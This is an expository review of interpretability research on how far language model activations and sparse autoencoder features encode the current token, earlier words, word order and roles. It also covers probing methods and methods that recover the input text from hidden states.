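# Word-level and bag-of-words content in sparse features of language model activations

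## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the kinds of word content

A large language model turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts what comes next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a stock of thousands or millions. Some features closely track a single word or punctuation mark. For example, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found features active only on apostrophes, only on full stops or only on the word "the".

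The features active on a passage therefore hold part of its wording, and someone who saw only the features could recover some of it. It is less clear how much they could recover, and which words. Common words and broad topics seem fairly easy to recover, while particular names and numbers seem harder. No study seems to have ranked classes of words by how easily they can be recovered, so this claim rests on several separate kinds of evidence.

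### Tokens and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, each of which is a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a group of digits. In the sentence "Maria Okafor paid 412 euros to a clinic in Lyon", a typical tokenizer keeps "paid" and "clinic" whole, probably splits "Okafor" into two or three pieces, and turns "412" into one or more tokens, depending on the model. Suppose "Lyon" is a single token and the text ends there.

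Current language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stack as a set of additions to a shared vector. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. Every layer then computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. At one position, after layer $\ell$, it equals

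$$a_\ell = e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $o_j$ is the output of layer $j$ there. "Activation" will mean this vector at one position and one layer.

Before the first layer, the vector at "Lyon" contains no information about Maria Okafor. Any such information arrives later through attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a vector at each position up to the current one, weights those vectors by how strongly the current position attends to each, and adds the weighted sum, after one more linear map, to the current position's stream. The vector at "Lyon" can therefore contain information about "Okafor" only if some head moved it there, directly or through a token in between.

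The residual stream has room for such traces. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of its dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information. They argued that parts of the stream are often reserved for information about tokens other than the present one. Whatever a layer writes to the stream stays there until a later layer subtracts it. They also saw hints of such subtraction in neurons and attention heads whose output roughly cancels their input.

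### Superposition

The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the model has things to represent. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. It can do this by superposition, which means using more directions than there are dimensions.

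*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a network can represent more properties of the text than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each property its own direction, with some interference, meaning that when one property is present, a measurement along a neighbouring direction gives slightly more than zero. This does little harm if the properties are sparse, because two of them then rarely occur together. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network was trained to store five properties in two dimensions. When all five occurred often, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all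 five, as a pentagon.

These were tiny networks on synthetic data, and the 2022 authors said that it was very unclear what would generalise to real ones. Liu and his co-authors supply some of the missing evidence. If $\nu$ unit vectors share $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions that comes to about 0.015, where 1 would mean the same direction. Liu and colleagues then examined the output matrices of four open model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Such a matrix has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the mean squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, as the geometry predicts.

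In their toy model, frequent items received long, nearly perpendicular vectors, while rare items had larger overlaps. If residual streams treat words the same way, a rare name like "Okafor" would be less well separated from its neighbours than a common word like "paid". This is still a guess, because the measurements on real models are of the output matrix, not of activations in the middle of the network.

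### How a sparse autoencoder works

Under superposition no single coordinate of an activation means anything much. An SAE looks for the directions instead. Let $a$ be an activation with $d$ coordinates. The encoder computes a sparse code $f$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually many times $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

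ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{a}$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this form on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, in versions with 512 to 131,072 features.

In general, a long vector can't be recovered from a shorter one. Bricken and colleagues explain that recovery becomes possible only because the long vector is mostly zeros, and that even then finding the exact answer is computationally intractable in general. The encoder, one matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, is a fast approximation that can miss a feature a slower search would have found.

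Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths weighted by $\lambda$. Suppose an activation consists of the offset plus a single feature direction of length one, at strength $s$. The loss is then $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, so the penalty makes even a feature that fits perfectly come out too weak. If $s$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero and the feature disappears. A word that left only a faint trace at "Lyon" could be lost this way.

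In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, and they trained the autoencoder on squared error alone. This ends the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly. It also gives every token the same number of active features, whether its context is a stock phrase or a sentence full of specific details. A variant called BatchTopK, which *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, keeps the largest $kB$ entries across a batch of $B$ activations, so one activation can use more features than another. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

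Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the number of active features, meaning non-zero entries in the code, averaged over many activations. The normalised squared error divides the SAE's error by the error of always answering with the mean activation $\bar{a}$:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert_2^2}.$$

Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than the mean.

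A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the word content was preserved. The measure weighs each part of an activation by its size, so a word that accounts for one per cent of the variance can be lost completely while adding only 0.01 to the error. Gao and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. Their SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on a scale where zeroing the activation counts as 0% and leaving it unchanged counts as 100%. Yet GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Both numbers are old, since the SAE dates from 2024 and GPT-4 from 2023, but a newer SAE would not remove the gap between them, because it comes from the choice of baseline.

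Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the features correspond to words. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of a particular structure must be tested separately.

### Lexical content, bag of words, topic and binding

"The activation contains the words" can refer to several kinds of information. Lexical content is information about which token is at the current position. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for it by training a classifier to predict the input token from the activation at that token's position. Bag-of-words content is information about which words occurred in the context, without their order or relations. Topic is coarser than bag-of-words content. Binding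 is information about which word fills which role.

The table shows what each would record at "Lyon", and whether that would change in two altered sentences. Sentence A is "A clinic paid 412 euros to Maria Okafor in Lyon", which has the same ten words and last token as the original. Sentence B is "Ana Petrov paid 380 euros to a dentist in Lyon".

| Kind of content | Record at "Lyon" | Changes in A? | Changes in B? |
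|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The current token is "Lyon" | No | No |
| Bag of words | "Maria", "Okafor", "paid", "412", "euros", "clinic" and the rest occurred | No | Yes |
| Topic | A payment for medical care, in France | No | No |
| Binding | Okafor paid, the clinic received, 412 counts the euros | Yes | Yes |

An activation could encode a complete bag of words without encoding who paid whom. It could also encode only the topic, which is easy to mistake for encoding the words. Someone told only that a text concerns a medical payment in France might correctly guess that it contains "euros" and "clinic", even if the activation encoded neither word, but would not guess "Okafor" or "412". Common words may therefore be easier to recover from activations partly because they are easier to guess from the topic, and a fair test has to separate such guesses from words the activation encodes.

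### What a probe can show

The standard test for any of these is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from activations or from sparse codes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear version as

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\, a + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $g$ turns the scores into a prediction. To test for bag-of-words content, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each by whether "clinic" occurred earlier, trains the probe on some of them and checks it on the others. If it beats chance on texts that it has not seen, and no other cue gives the answer away, information about the word was there.

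The model may not use the information that a probe recovers. The probe's weights are fitted to the researcher's labels, and the model's later layers may ignore the direction that the probe picks out. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on synthetic tasks in which the probed property was random noise with respect to the task, and probes still recovered it well above chance. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke up a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and switched off different sets of them to see which affected the model's behaviour. The features that lined up best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that the model used.

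A name stored in a model's activations can be recovered even if the model never uses it. Whether the model uses the name matters when a researcher cites the word a probe found to explain the model's answer.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well on a grammatical property by memorising which word is which. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and see whether the probe learns those too. Such memorisation is a problem for studying grammar, but it is informative here because a probe can memorise word identities only if the activations hold them.

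### Three points at which a word can go missing

Suppose a researcher looks at the features active at "Lyon" and finds no sign of "Okafor". The word may be missing from the activation, because no attention head copied it there or because a later layer removed it. The activation may contain the word, but the sparse code may have lost it. Or the code may contain it, but the researcher may have used a readout (a procedure that turns the activation or code back into words) that fails to recover it.

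A word is missing from the code when the SAE has no feature for it, when stronger features fill the limit on active features, or when the encoder fails to pick the right feature. Raising the limit does not always help. In a synthetic experiment with 128 known directions, Lamsiyah and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. The true directions in a language model are unknown, so these figures do not carry over to one.

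A readout can miss a word that is present in the code. For example, someone might check one feature, find it inactive and conclude that the word is absent. The same survey warns against this because an SAE may spread one concept over several features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a general one. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, can also omit words that are present and add words that are absent.

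Training the same kind of probe on the activation $a$ and on the code $f$ helps to show where a name such as "Okafor" is lost. If the probe on $a$ detects the name and the probe on $f$ does not, the SAE may have lost it. This is more likely if a probe also detects the name in the reconstruction error $a - \hat{a}$. If the probe on $f$ detects the name but a written description omits it, the loss occurred in the description.

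If a probe fails on the activation itself, the result is hard to interpret, because the word may be absent or present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, so the second possibility is real. A stronger probe can settle the question only if it succeeds. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses, a probe that can compute more is also more likely to work out a property that the network itself never uses. This is a serious concern for "who paid whom", because a capable probe might assemble the answer from scattered clues. It matters less for "Okafor", because a probe cannot work out a rare surname from an activation that holds no trace of it.

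## How one activation holds the current word and the words before it

As the layers add to the activation at "Lyon", the embedding of "Lyon" becomes a smaller part of the total. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The embedding, including the position information GPT-2 adds to it, had a length of about 3.1. The length of the rest of the activation grew from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23.

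The two parts also pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.35 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). If that average holds near the last layer, the added part contributes roughly 9.7 × (−0.35) ≈ −3.4 along the direction of the embedding, which is enough to cancel the embedding. Balogh takes the negative cosine as a sign that context overwrites the token's identity. But the layers could also have rewritten the word along other directions, where a measurement along the original embedding would miss it but a probe trained separately at each layer can find it.

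### Joining the pieces of a split word

A word split into several tokens is harder to identify from one token's embedding than a single-token word like "Lyon". Suppose the tokenizer splits "Okafor" into "Ok", "af" and "or". At the last piece, the activation starts as the embedding of "or", as it would in any other word ending in that piece. The model has to use the earlier pieces to identify the word.

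Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, combines the pieces of a split word. They took English words that are normally a single token, such as "poor", and split them in two, such as "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they compared the activation at the last piece with the activation for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", but only 0.48 for "error" when it was split into "err" and "or".

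These differences affect the model's next-token predictions. Among the fifth of splits with the highest cosine, the model's top prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. After "advance" + "d", for example, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had begun a new word.

To find where the model joins the pieces of a word, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another to see how the result changes. In a pair such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", the last piece is the same, so any difference must come from the piece before it. They copied the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) from the run that had joined its word well into the run that had not. On average, this closed 53% of the gap, moving the second run's late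 activation about halfway towards "poor".

When two words shared their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", that patch closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the layer's MLP, which transforms each position on its own, again closed 53%. Attention therefore brings a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. Ordinary neighbouring words depend far less on this attention signal. Patching the same attention output between phrases like "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6% of the gap, against 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

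Joining more pieces takes a few more layers. The model had mostly joined two pieces by layer 2 and six by layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information about the first. All twelve models in the study went through the same two steps. Joining took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to relative positions, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

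*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the last position of a split word loses information about the individual tokens in early layers, while the whole word becomes readable there. This makes it easier to recover "Okafor" if the model has joined the tokens correctly, but if it hasn't, the individual tokens may no longer be recoverable from that position either.

None of this evidence comes from actual names. Busigin and Pinter needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so they left out every word that the tokenizer always splits. They note that joining arguably matters most for these words, which include rare words, technical terms and proper names.

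They also trained a probe on layer 2 to predict whether a split will succeed. Given one split from the most successful fifth and one from the least successful fifth, the probe identified the more successful one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in sentences. With shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to chance. Running the trained probe doesn't require an intact version of the word, so someone could apply it to surnames, but its accuracy on them is unknown.

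### The current word at different depths

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained separate probes to predict a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They did this at every layer of 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. When a word was split into several tokens, they used the activation at the last one. The table gives the share of words that a linear probe got right in some of their English results.

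| Model and property | Embedding | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, lexeme | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 XL, lexeme | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B, lexeme | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

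Lexeme accuracy falls with depth in every model, but the larger and newer models keep about three quarters of their accuracy through the last layer. Inflection accuracy stays above 0.9 almost everywhere. In Qwen2.5-7B, lexeme accuracy rises slightly before it falls. This would be consistent with the model combining the tokens of split words, since the last token alone often doesn't identify the word, but Llama 3.1 shows no such rise.

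Li and Subramani also ran a control task with random labels for the word forms. For Llama 3.1 8B, the control probe scored about 0.87 at the embedding, 0.65 halfway through the layers and 0.63 at the last layer. The lexeme probe did only slightly better than this control. They conclude that lexeme accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. They describe the gap between the two probes as close to zero, although it reaches about 0.18 in their English results.

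The control scores are a better measure of how well words can be recovered, because a probe can learn random labels only by identifying the word form. The control score at the last layer is 0.63, so one matrix multiplication is still enough to identify the word form in most cases. The current word is therefore fairly easy to read from an activation at any depth.

Rare lexemes caused most of the errors, and in Turkish, where each word has many forms, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Li and Subramani acknowledge that part of the decline may be due to a harder task, since a lexeme probe has to choose among far more answers than an inflection probe. Their English test words were nouns, verbs and adjectives spelled in letters, so the results don't cover numbers.

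They also compared the residual stream with the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme at the current position with an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream, but only 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention outputs. This makes sense if the current word mostly stays in the residual stream while attention adds information from other positions.

### What stays the same when a word changes its use

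A word can be identifiable in every sentence and still look rather different from one sentence to the next. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of it stays the same. They chose words with two uses, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged the activations for each use. They then split each average into four parts:

$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}.$$

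Here $M_{i,c}$ is the average activation of word $i$ in class $c$, for instance "walk" as a verb, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\alpha_i$ is shared by all uses of "walk", and $\beta_c$ is shared by all verbs. The remainder, $\gamma_{i,c}$, is specific to "walk" as a verb.

In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, $\alpha$ made up 66% to 85% of the differences among these averages for nouns and verbs, and 83% to 90% for subjects and objects. The combination part $\gamma$ made up under 1% at the embedding and grew to between 5% and 24% with depth. It held information about how a word was used, since a probe on Pythia 1.4B could still distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy after Houghton and colleagues had removed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where guessing would give 50%. They call word representations both abstract and holistic because an activation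 contains parts that many uses share and a part specific to one combination.

Some of $\gamma$ may come from how networks learn and have little to do with English. Small networks trained on an artificial language without any such combinations developed a detectable $\gamma$ in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance, though it was tiny.

For single occurrences, the fixed part of the word accounts for only 19% to 38% of the variation, its class for 1% to 3%, and the combination of the two for 2% to 8%. The other 56% to 72% is specific to the context. An SAE feature adds the same direction whenever it is active, so one feature could capture the fixed part of "walk" and identify the word, but other features would have to account for more than half of the variation. All of the test words were common enough to appear at least ten times in each use, and nearly all were single tokens.

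### How earlier words enter

The context-specific part is where traces of "Okafor" would have to be. Attention heads put them there, and the weighted sum that one head adds at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, M x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads at position $j$, $M$ is a fixed linear map, and the weights $w_{tj}$ add up to 1.

Suppose a head at "Lyon" gives weight 0.3 to "Okafor" and 0.2 to "clinic". It adds a single vector, which is 0.3 times the mapped vector of "Okafor" plus 0.2 times that of "clinic". If the two words swapped places but kept their vectors and weights, the head would add the same vector. The words can still be identified as long as $M$ keeps them distinct, but their order is lost unless something else records it.

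Trained models can record word order. Earlier layers may have added information about position or neighbouring words to the vector at "Okafor" before a head reads it. Attention weights can also depend on distance, as they must when a head picks out the preceding piece of a split word. But a model has to learn these methods, whereas attention produces a weighted mixture of words by design.

Researchers tested sentence vectors for word content and word order before current language models existed. Adi and colleagues (2017) trained one classifier to tell whether a given word occurred in a sentence and another to tell which of two words came first. Conneau and colleagues (2018) trained one probe to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained and another to detect sentences in which they had swapped two neighbouring words. Both studies mostly used averages of word vectors and recurrent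 networks as encoders, so their scores don't carry over to today's models, but word content and word order still need separate tests.

There is indirect evidence that activations accumulate context as a text goes on. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used activations from Llama 3.1 8B as targets for decoding brain recordings. The embeddings carried no information about the story so far, but at layer 20 of 32, the activations of consecutive words were strongly correlated. Activations that hold many of the same earlier words would be correlated in this way, but so would activations that share a topic.

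Gao and colleagues found that activations at later positions are harder for an SAE to reconstruct, and suggest that later activations contain more features. The first position is an exception for a different reason, because its activation often has more than ten times the norm of the others and acts as an attention sink.

Still, the model doesn't need to store every word at "Lyon". A later layer can attend to the position of "Okafor" again and fetch the name from there. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the later layers fetch this way in SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They ran the remaining layers on activations from each layer, but replaced the output of attention with a typical value. The predictions then differed from the model's own by about 0.9 nats on average, where 0 means identical predictions. When they let the activation attend to earlier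 positions again, but still cut attention among those positions, the difference fell to about 0.15 nats.

This experiment tested next-word prediction, so it doesn't show which earlier words an activation contains. A model could store a name and also fetch it again. But the result does mean that the model's predictions need not get worse if the name is missing at "Lyon", so training may put little pressure on the model to keep it there.

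### Roles, order and the bag of words

An older idea about how vectors could represent sentences makes the difference between a bag of words and a bound sentence precise. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, apply it to current models. Each word is a filler with a vector $f_i$, and each place in the sentence, such as subject or object, is a role with a vector $r_i$. The sentence is the sum of their products:

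$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

The product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every coordinate of $f$ multiplied by every coordinate of $r$. If no role vector is a linear combination of the others, each role $j$ has a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying $T$ by $u_j$ then gives back exactly the word in role $j$, so the $u_j$ for "payer" would give "Okafor".

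If all roles have the same vector $r$, the sum becomes $\big(\sum_i f_i\big) \otimes r$, a bag of words that records which words occurred but not who did what. Zhang and McCoy give a similar example with numbers, where a plain sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1.

Real models could lie anywhere between these extremes. Suppose the word vectors are perpendicular, all vectors have length one, and two roles have cosine $\rho$. Replacing one word with another changes $T$ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, whatever $\rho$ is. Swapping the words in the two roles changes it by

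$$(f_1 - f_2) \otimes (r_1 - r_2), \quad \text{which has length } 2\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With perpendicular roles this is 2, so a swap is easier to notice than a replacement. It falls to 0.63 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.28 at $\rho = 0.98$. A model with very similar role vectors would represent the words clearly but the roles only faintly, so a little noise could hide who paid whom without hiding that "Okafor" occurred.

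Zhang and McCoy tested how well sums of this kind match real activations. They used 77 occupations and 5 verbs to write sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." and fitted word and role vectors to the activations at the full stop. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and more than 90% in sentence-embedding models. Linear probes on the same activations recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

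So one activation can hold both words and roles in a form that a linear probe can read, at least for a short sentence. But the test was easy, because the subject's role always matched its position in the sentence, and the probe only had to distinguish 77 occupations that were all in its training data. A surname in the middle of a long document would be much harder to read.

### How many words fit: an illustration

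A simple calculation shows how the number of words matters. It uses made-up vectors and is not a measurement of any model. Give each of $V$ words a random direction $u_v$ of length one in $d$ dimensions, and let the activation be the sum of the directions of the $k$ words in the context. To test whether a word is present, take the dot product of its direction with the activation. For a word that is present this gives

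$$u_v \cdot a = 1 + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{typical size of the noise} \approx \sqrt{k/d},$$

and for an absent word it gives the noise alone. The noise comes from the small overlaps between random directions.

With $V$ words to check, the unluckiest absent word will score about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ times the typical noise. Setting this equal to 1, the average score of a present word, gives the limit

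$$k \approx \frac{d}{2 \ln V}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ and $V = 50{,}000$, the limit is about 190 words. At that limit, roughly half of the present words would score below the highest-scoring absent word. For every present word to score above every absent one, the number of present words, $k$, must fall to about 70.

Weaker words are much harder to read when the weights are unequal. If 100 words have weight 1 and one more, perhaps a surname from the start of the text, has weight 0.25, the typical noise is about 0.16. The surname scores around 0.25, but the highest-scoring absent word reaches about 0.73, and about 2,700 absent words out of the 50,000 score above 0.25 by chance. The surname therefore can't be distinguished from absent words, though the other 100 words remain mostly readable.

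Unlike in this example, real activations contain much besides words, which adds noise. But a trained probe can do better than a plain dot product by avoiding the directions that interfere most. The example also assumes that every word is equally well separated from the rest, whereas Liu and colleagues found that rare items overlap more than frequent ones in their toy model.

The faint surname is still in the vector, however. Someone who had identified the other 100 words exactly could subtract them, leaving only 0.25 times the surname's direction. The surname would still score 0.25, but the best absent word would now score only about 0.02. Whether the surname can be recovered therefore depends on how much effort goes into decoding the vector.

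### Recovering the exact text

In principle, an activation can determine the whole text before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, two different texts give different final activations at their last tokens. The proof treats the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with measure zero. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initial weights therefore almost surely fall outside the measure-zero set, and the researchers show that gradient descent doesn't lead into it.

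According to this result, replacing "Okafor" with another surname must change the activation at "Lyon", but the change is only guaranteed not to be exactly zero. The result also assumes exact arithmetic. According to the paper, rounding the weights or activations to a few levels could give two texts the same activation, but its tests found no such case in billions of comparisons across six models.

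They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text given the activation at every position in one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the activation there, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 500,000 trials. Someone with only the last activation could not check the tokens one at a time, and trying every ten-token text would take about $10^{47}$ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

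Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried another method on GPT-2 small, again with one activation per position. At each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's activation matched the target, then looked for a real token near that embedding. On ten-token texts from the web, they recovered 66.9% of the texts in full by checking up to 2,000 nearby tokens at each position, and 97.5% by checking up to 10,000 and using more steps of gradient descent. They also compared the method with SIPIT on 100 texts, and SIPIT recovered all of them and was far faster.

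Their failures were mostly common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, while words with more content were recovered almost perfectly. Names were therefore not the hardest words to recover here, probably because each activation only had to reveal the token at its own position, with all earlier tokens already known. A search like this can recover "Okafor" from the activations at its own pieces, even if the activation at "Lyon" holds no trace of it.

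Text can be recovered from a single vector produced by a different kind of model. Słowikowski and Majewski describe a method by Morris and colleagues that trains a second model to recover a sentence from its embedding by revising a guess until the guess's embedding matches. These embeddings come from models trained to summarise a text in one vector. Language models aren't trained to do this in their middle activations, so success with sentence embeddings is limited evidence about "Lyon".

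Exact recovery also uses much more information than a probe has. The search can run the model on each guess, use the earlier tokens, and exploit very small differences between activations. When Słowikowski and Majewski recovered a text correctly, the mean squared difference between the rebuilt and the given activations was around $10^{-11}$, and for texts with an error it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. A linear probe has to find a word with one fixed weighted sum that works for every text, and a difference that small would be lost among the other variation. The two kinds of result are therefore compatible, since a probe may fail to find the pieces of a split word at its last position even though changing one piece would still alter the activation slightly.

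An SAE's encoder is closer to the probe, since it applies one matrix and a cut-off. The SAE's reconstruction also leaves an error. If that error is even 1% of the variance, a search for an exact match will fail, although a search for the nearest match might still succeed.

Fixed directions may also be unreliable because a word's direction may change with context. Gu and colleagues found that the direction in which an activation must change to make a given next token more likely depends heavily on the context. Halfway through SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, no single direction per layer can have an average cosine above 0.30 and 0.35, respectively, with the directions the model uses. They measured this for upcoming tokens, and nobody seems to have done the same for earlier ones. If the trace of "Okafor" also changes direction with context, a probe or feature with a single fixed direction would detect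 it in only some texts.

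## How sparse autoencoders give features to tokens and phrases

An SAE has a fixed number of features, far fewer than the words and phrases it has to represent. Training favors common tokens because every occurrence of a token adds to the loss. An activation is also much like the one the model would produce from the last few tokens of the text alone, so a feature for a common token removes a good deal of error each time it is active.

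### Why common tokens come first

The average loss is a sum over tokens, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_t p(t)\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L} \mid t],$$

where $p(t)$ is the share of training activations that come from token $t$. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the training text and a rare surname makes up one token in ten million. If a feature for each removed the same error per occurrence, the feature for "the" would lower the average loss 500,000 times as much.

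In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted short sequences of tokens in a large collection of web pages and found many that were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence. They compare the SAE to a regression on unbalanced data, where training on squared error gives poor predictions for rare values.

They also measured how much an activation depends on its last few tokens. In every layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, the last three tokens alone usually gave a good approximation of the activation for the whole text. They then compared activations from full texts with the activation each vocabulary token produces alone. More than 20% of the time, the closest match was the text's own last token or a near-identical form of it, even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

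The longer post on the same work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, adds that these approximations are close only in squared error, and that the model predicts much worse from them. But SAEs are trained on squared error, so training should favor learning the last few tokens first.

### Running every token through the model alone

Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 small every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which SAE features became strongly active. They used RES-JB, a public set of SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs such as "of the". The two groups overlap. They don't show how they arrived at these estimates, so the figures are best treated as rough.

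In layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one single token. For 39% of those features, the test correctly predicted the token that activates the feature most, and for 66% it predicted at least one token that activates it. Single tokens therefore explain some of the behaviour of about half of all the layer's features (0.76 × 0.66 ≈ 0.50).

The other 24% did not respond to any token on its own. A minority of layer 8 features also stayed inactive on all 212,000 of the most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm looked at these by hand and found more interesting meanings. In later layers, more features respond to common pairs of tokens than to single tokens.

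They also labelled the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to a single token or its close variants, such as "in", "told", "example" or the fragment "Ste". Others responded to groups of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". One feature responded to numbers in general, and another to the name-like pieces "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf". The number feature can show that "412" is a number, but other features would have to show which one.

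In layers 5, 8 and 11, reconstruction error for single tokens also fell as their frequency in web text rose, and common tokens activated fewer features. The effect was weaker for token pairs, probably because common pairs consist of common tokens that the SAE already reconstructs well.

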